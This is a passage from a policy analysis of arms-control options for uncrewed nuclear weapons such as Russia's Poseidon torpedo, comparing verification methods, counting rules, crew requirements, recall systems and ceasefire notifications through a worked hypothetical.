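Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are closer to the commission. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but the paper gives their own views. They argue that arms control has succeeded by using "physical measurements that can be independently validated by trained experts". Under the INF Treaty, for example, a detector could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 by the neutrons their warheads emitted.

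AI has no equivalent measurement, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Some researchers study the internal parts of neural networks to work out how the networks reach their outputs, but the results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, there is also no universally accepted benchmark for deciding objectively whether something is a fully autonomous weapon.

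Altmann disagrees with Fujimoto and Benz less than their conclusions suggest. Fujimoto and Benz are concerned with detecting dangerous behaviour before it happens. Altmann agrees that inspectors cannot rule out an autonomous mode in advance. His proposal works only because it checks attacks that have already taken place, which would be too late to help against a nuclear weapon.

The lack of a physical measurement of autonomy is most serious for weapons whose behaviour comes from machine learning. No public evidence shows that Poseidon uses machine learning. If it follows a short set of fixed rules, as the analyst H. I. Sutton's account suggests, a competent inspector could read those rules and say what they do. The inspector would still need permission to read them and a way to make sure that nobody replaced them later.

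Fujimoto and Benz also compare military AI with biological weapons. Governments have discussed formal verification for the Biological Weapons Convention for decades without agreeing on it, partly because many countries and companies do biological research and most of it has peaceful uses. Nuclear delivery vehicles are an easier case. Only a few governments build them, and a nuclear torpedo has no peaceful use, so inspectors would at least know which objects to examine.

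Among other options, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments could agree which parts of a military AI system to share for inspection, or limit the computing power that goes into such systems. They think computing power may track risk more closely in military systems than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test. It seems unlikely to hold for a torpedo's choice between stored targets, which would take very little computing power.

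Recent research on verifying AI agreements has mostly dealt with much larger systems than a weapon's onboard computer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for finding unauthorised data centres and unauthorised AI training, such as looking for cooling equipment in satellite images and monitoring electricity use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly covers the large-scale development and deployment of AI. These methods rely on the size and power consumption of data centres, which far exceed those of a computer inside a torpedo.

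Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that even with access to a data centre, they would find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

### What today's politics would allow

Every method that could check software needs more access than the United States and Russia have ever given each other, and governments have become less willing to accept inspections of any kind. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

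Some proposals for replacing New START would do without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* recommends keeping the treaty's central limits and resuming its notifications and data exchanges. Each side would also expose its weapons so that the other could count them by satellite.

Russia could bring its Poseidons out onto a quay for American satellites to photograph. If Russia declared them as long-endurance uncrewed vehicles, the United States could count them in the photographs to check compliance with a limit on such vehicles. The photographs would not help it check a rule about how a Poseidon chooses its target, because that would depend on software.

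## Would an autonomy category add anything to existing limits?

A photograph of Poseidons on a quay would show how many Russia has, but not whether anybody could stop one after launch. Arms control specialists disagree about whether a treaty needs to address the ability to stop a weapon after launch. Some would count or ban an uncrewed nuclear weapon by its range, payload and propulsion, much as negotiators have always done. Others think that having no human on board creates dangers that numerical limits cannot address.

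### Counting a torpedo like a missile

The first approach comes from Vaddi and Acton's *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2020), a proposal for a treaty to follow New START. They define a nuclear-powered torpedo as "an unmanned, undersea, nuclear-powered weapon-delivery vehicle". Each torpedo would count toward the same three limits as land-based and submarine-launched missiles, even if it carried a conventional warhead. The definition doesn't mention how the torpedo steers, who chooses its target or whether anyone can recall it, so two torpedoes with different software would count the same.

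They include torpedoes because either country could otherwise get around the ceiling by building them. They also expect the torpedoes to be fairly easy to count, because Russia reportedly plans to carry Poseidon on dedicated submarines, much as it carries ballistic missiles.

They would also strengthen New START's weak rule on new kinds of strategic weapon. Such weapons would count automatically, and the parties would negotiate only the practical arrangements. The hypothetical uncrewed bomber with a range of 10,000 kilometres would then presumably count without anyone having to define autonomy.

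Vaddi and Acton would ban nuclear-powered cruise missiles such as Burevestnik at every stage from research to deployment. They argue that these missiles are expensive and difficult to develop, that testing them endangers the environment, and that they add little militarily because Russia has other weapons that can get past missile defences. None of these reasons depends on what the missile does without human input.

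Numerical limits can also address a particular danger. New START allowed about 2.2 warheads for each deployed missile or bomber. Vaddi and Acton want a lower ratio, which would push Russia to put fewer warheads on its silo-based missiles, making them less tempting targets for a first strike. But a lower ratio would not discourage Russia from building Poseidons, since each carries a single warhead.

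The wider programme in Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, relies on similar methods. It contains nine proposals, including these:

- The United States and Russia would tell each other twice a year how many sea-launched cruise missiles they had deployed, sorted by range and type of warhead.
- China, Russia and the United States would notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and of missile defence tests.
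- The same three countries would keep their spacecraft out of agreed zones around high-altitude satellites.

The last proposal would cover only where a spacecraft went, so nobody would have to prove whether it was built for repair or sabotage. The anti-satellite talks of the 1970s failed over that problem.

### Dangers that a count misses

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a fault or an intruder in the software is harder to stop on an uncrewed aircraft or torpedo, because nobody is on board to disable the misbehaving system or cut its power, as a bomber's crew could. Malware could enter through maintenance equipment before departure, so an intruder would not need a radio link. In the worst case, which they consider less likely, a third party could take control of one country's weapon and use it to attack another, starting a war between them.

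Some researchers propose prohibitions. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, suggests that nuclear powers agree to keep a crew on every nuclear-armed submarine, aircraft or other platform designed to return. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends that the United States and China agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels.

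A third proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) suggest in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. They believe no such system is in operation yet.

These proposals are compatible with Vaddi and Acton's because governments could count Poseidon under one agreement and forbid uncrewed nuclear bombers under another. It is harder to decide whether a weapon's autonomy should affect the count.

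### Thirty torpedoes on each side

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each have 30 nuclear torpedoes, six on each of five submarines. That number is realistic, since an article cited by Su and colleagues says Russia wants 30 Poseidon torpedoes. Every torpedo carries one warhead and travels at 70 knots. Country A's torpedoes come up every four hours to receive any order to stop, while Country B's have no receiver.

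Under Vaddi and Acton's rules, each of the two forces would count as 30 delivery vehicles, 30 warheads and 30 launchers. The equal counts are meaningful because each country could attack the same number of harbours, and neither could add torpedoes without using up more of its allowance.

Suppose each country fires ten torpedoes at targets 41 hours away, and they agree to a ceasefire after six hours. Country A can order its torpedoes to stop, but Country B cannot. If the order works on nine torpedoes out of ten, an average of one of A's will still arrive, compared with all ten of B's, assuming nobody intercepts them. Both countries' torpedoes count equally toward the ceiling.

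Recall would have to be very reliable to save the ceasefire. If each of A's ten torpedoes has a 90 percent chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stop is 35 percent. At 99 percent reliability, it rises to 90 percent. In a real war the failures might not be independent, because losing one transmitter could leave all ten torpedoes running.

Accidents show a similar contrast. Assume that each torpedo has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaving its submarine without orders:

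| | Torpedoes | Average time between accidents that nobody can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, recall works nine times in ten | 30 | About 330 years |
| Country B, no recall | 30 | About 33 years |
| Country B after halving its force | 15 | About 67 years |
| Country B after cutting its force by nine-tenths | 3 | About 330 years |

The accident rate is invented, but the comparison would be the same at any low rate. A numerical limit reduces the danger because fewer weapons mean fewer accidents, but Country B would have to scrap 27 of its 30 torpedoes to gain as much safety as a fairly reliable recall system would provide.

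If the torpedoes can be recalled, an enemy might also steal the stop command, a risk that the table leaves out and that the Strategic Air Command feared with missiles. Country A might respond by building more torpedoes or by leaving the receiver out of some of them.

### What a separate category would record

An autonomy category would help here only if it distinguished A's torpedoes from B's. The draft clause on recall would do so, since it counts only weapons that no human can stop. But inspectors would have to believe that A's receivers worked, that the software acted on the signals they received, and that neither would change after the inspection.

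The easier rule to check is a limit on uncrewed vehicles that can operate for more than six hours. It would put both forces in the same category, and if it allowed ten vehicles, each country would have to scrap 20 torpedoes. That would be a gain, but Vaddi and Acton's method could achieve it with a separate cap on nuclear-powered torpedoes, without mentioning autonomy. The six-hour rule would add the most by covering vehicles that do not exist yet, such as a battery-powered torpedo or a long-range nuclear drone.

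Negotiators could also give governments a reason to build recall systems, much as New START's counting rule favoured bombers. A new treaty could count a torpedo as one weapon if its owner had demonstrated a working recall system, and as three if not. Country A's torpedoes would then count as 30 weapons towards the limit, and Country B's as 90.

### Whether a limit gives permission

Critics of a quota could object that allowing Russia ten Poseidons would amount to accepting them. Su and colleagues report a related complaint from officials of countries without nuclear weapons, who said in closed meetings that pledges of human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

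Any arms limit can be criticized for seeming to approve the weapons it permits. New START permitted 1,550 warheads on each side, and few of its supporters thought that number desirable in itself. For a weapon already in testing, the realistic alternative to a quota may be no limit at all. The objection is stronger for weapons that nobody has built. A quota of 20 uncrewed nuclear bombers could encourage an air force to ask for 20, while governments could accept a ban more easily because they would have nothing to dismantle.

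By Coe and Vaynman's logic, a ban on one type of weapon might need less monitoring than a ban on all nuclear weapons, since three hidden Poseidons would hardly change the military balance. But they could still cause an accident, so a ban meant to prevent accidents would need stricter monitoring than one meant to preserve the balance.

### Weapons that survive a first strike

The 2021 CNAS paper acknowledges that some governments may see uncrewed nuclear weapons as essential for retaliation, because the weapons can stay in the air or hidden at sea for long periods. Taking them away could make a worried government more dangerous. According to Su and colleagues, a government that doubts its forces would survive an attack might prepare to launch its missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads land.

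This is a good reason to be careful with deep cuts, but a weaker one for leaving Poseidon unlimited, which can threaten only coastal targets. The torpedo also survives mainly because it is deep, fast and hard to find, so being able to choose which harbour to attack would add little to its survivability.

A recall requirement would be harder to agree on. Listening for orders could reveal a torpedo's position, so a government worried about its ability to retaliate would have a military reason to refuse the requirement. It might accept a limit on numbers more readily.

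### Rules about behaviour

The 2021 CNAS paper argues that governments can agree on how autonomous vehicles behave even if they cannot inspect the software, because outsiders can see what a vehicle does. Its model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for ships and aircraft that operated near each other.

Such rules reduce incidents without eliminating them. The CNAS report of 2024 notes that the 1972 agreement made collisions rarer and less severe, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. Agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly clashes on their border from 2020 onwards, though they may have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

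A rule for nuclear torpedoes might forbid releasing them in peacetime except in announced tests, or sending them within 1,000 kilometres of another nuclear power's coast. The distance limit would leave less than eight hours to react to a violation by a torpedo moving at 70 knots. It would also be harder to monitor than a rule for ships. Horowitz and colleagues note that the analyst H. I. Sutton doubts Russian claims that Poseidon is quiet, so a rival might hear one moving at full speed. A Poseidon waiting on the seabed would be much harder to find.

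Rules of behaviour are also weakest in wartime. Before the First World War, the law required attackers to look after the crews of captured merchant ships. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves, and the rules collapsed. In its 2024 report, CNAS similarly expects that the United States or China might set aside the report's proposed measures in a serious crisis. Rules of behaviour are therefore better suited to preventing accidents on patrol than to stopping a torpedo that keeps going after a ceasefire.

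### Four legal forms compared

Each of the four forms in the table deals with a different part of the problem.

| Legal form | Main risk it addresses | Evidence it needs | Does it cover Poseidon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted sub-limit on long-endurance uncrewed vehicles | A large or rapidly growing force | Number of vehicles and launch tubes, and how long the vehicles can run | Yes |
| Crew requirement for platforms designed to return | Faults, hacking or lost contact on patrol | A crew compartment, and assurance that uncrewed craft carry no nuclear weapons | No, because it makes one-way trips |
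| Rule of conduct | Dangerous encounters and patrols in peacetime | The vehicle's position and movements | Yes, but with weak monitoring under water |
| Declaration or notification | Misunderstanding after a test, a fault or a loss of contact | The owner's word, compared with what sensors detect | Yes, if the text includes torpedoes |

The crew requirement is simple, but its reach depends heavily on its exemption for one-way vehicles. The CNAS paper of 2021 exempts missiles, bombs and torpedoes. It also mentions that Russia might not want to give up Poseidon, but the exemption would let Russia keep that torpedo. The requirement would prohibit uncrewed bombers that could patrol for days, and a crew would make the most difference on those aircraft.

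That requirement may be harder to check than it looks. Inspectors can see that a drone has no cockpit, but the 2024 CNAS report lists whether an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a nuclear weapon among the things other governments cannot readily verify. The report still recommends banning nuclear weapons aboard such vehicles, and the ban is the only one of its main measures that neither country could suspend. Su and colleagues would extend their ban to every autonomous vehicle able to carry nuclear weapons, so that a government could not evade it by calling the vehicle conventional. That would be easier to check but would restrict armed forces more, since they would also have to give up some conventional weapons.

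Declarations require the least access. The 1971 accident agreement includes a duty to announce missile launches, which a short amendment could extend to torpedoes. The CNAS report also suggests signals that would show when an operator had lost control of an uncrewed vehicle. Poseidon might be unable to send such a signal from deep water, but its owner could report the torpedo's last known position by hotline.

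None of these forms would stop a torpedo that was already under way when a ceasefire began. The two governments could still reduce the harm by agreeing in advance that, at a ceasefire, each would notify the other of how many torpedoes were under way, their targets and their arrival times. In the example above, B's enemy would then have 35 hours to evacuate harbours and try to intercept the torpedoes.

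This promise to warn of a nuclear explosion would be more credible than most because it would apply during the ceasefire. The 2021 CNAS paper argues that the best rules are those a government would harm itself by breaking. A government that wanted the ceasefire to last would have good reason to give the warning, since an unannounced nuclear explosion would probably restart the war.

### What governments might accept

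Most recent work favours confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as notices, hotlines and information exchanges, that make an unintended war less likely. Participants in a workshop described by FAS (2026) often compared AI with nuclear weapons, but concluded that the two technologies differ fundamentally and that AI needs new frameworks for managing risk. CNAS (2025) urges the United States to pursue risk reduction and crisis management with both China and Russia, though it recognises the obstacles.

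On 16 July 2026, a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders adopted the Rome Declaration, which calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) takes the idea seriously but argues that governments should not wait for a treaty and could begin by sharing their principles for human control with each other, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems and agreeing how to communicate about AI incidents. Like most of the human-control pledges, the proposed treaty concerns the decision to launch much more than what a weapon does after launch.

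The SIPRI proposal for a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons does cover the weapons themselves. Su and colleagues present it as an achievable near-term goal, although they also say that blanket bans are unlikely because governments want any advantage the technology offers. The two views are consistent only while no country depends on such weapons, and Russia could have Poseidon on combat duty before 2030. The ban would also need to define these weapons carefully, since a definition based on target selection would probably exclude Poseidon.

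Perry World House doubts that the Cold War treaty model can be adapted to three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes in several regions. It sees better prospects for agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, where public concern has already created some momentum. It also rejects the common argument that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, on the grounds that armed forces take years to absorb new technology. Poseidon, for example, was still in testing eight years after Putin announced it.

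The difficulty of bringing China into a treaty matters less for a limit on nuclear torpedoes than for a limit on whole arsenals, because China has not announced such a weapon. The bigger obstacle is that the United States has not announced one either, so only Russia would be giving something up, and it would want something in return. Acton and colleagues argue that governments should negotiate such one-sided concessions as part of a package.

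Another proposal by Acton and colleagues could help to balance a limit on Poseidon by addressing Russia's fear that American missile interceptors based in Europe could threaten its ICBMs. The United States would let a Russian ship measure the interceptors' top speed during test flights, which would show whether they were fast enough to do so. Acton and colleagues think this would not help Russia to defeat the interceptors.

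The 2021 proposal dealt with much of that complaint at the time. But in January 2025 President Trump announced the Golden Dome, a major expansion of missile defences for the United States, and Russia would learn little about that expansion from measuring the speed of interceptors in Europe.
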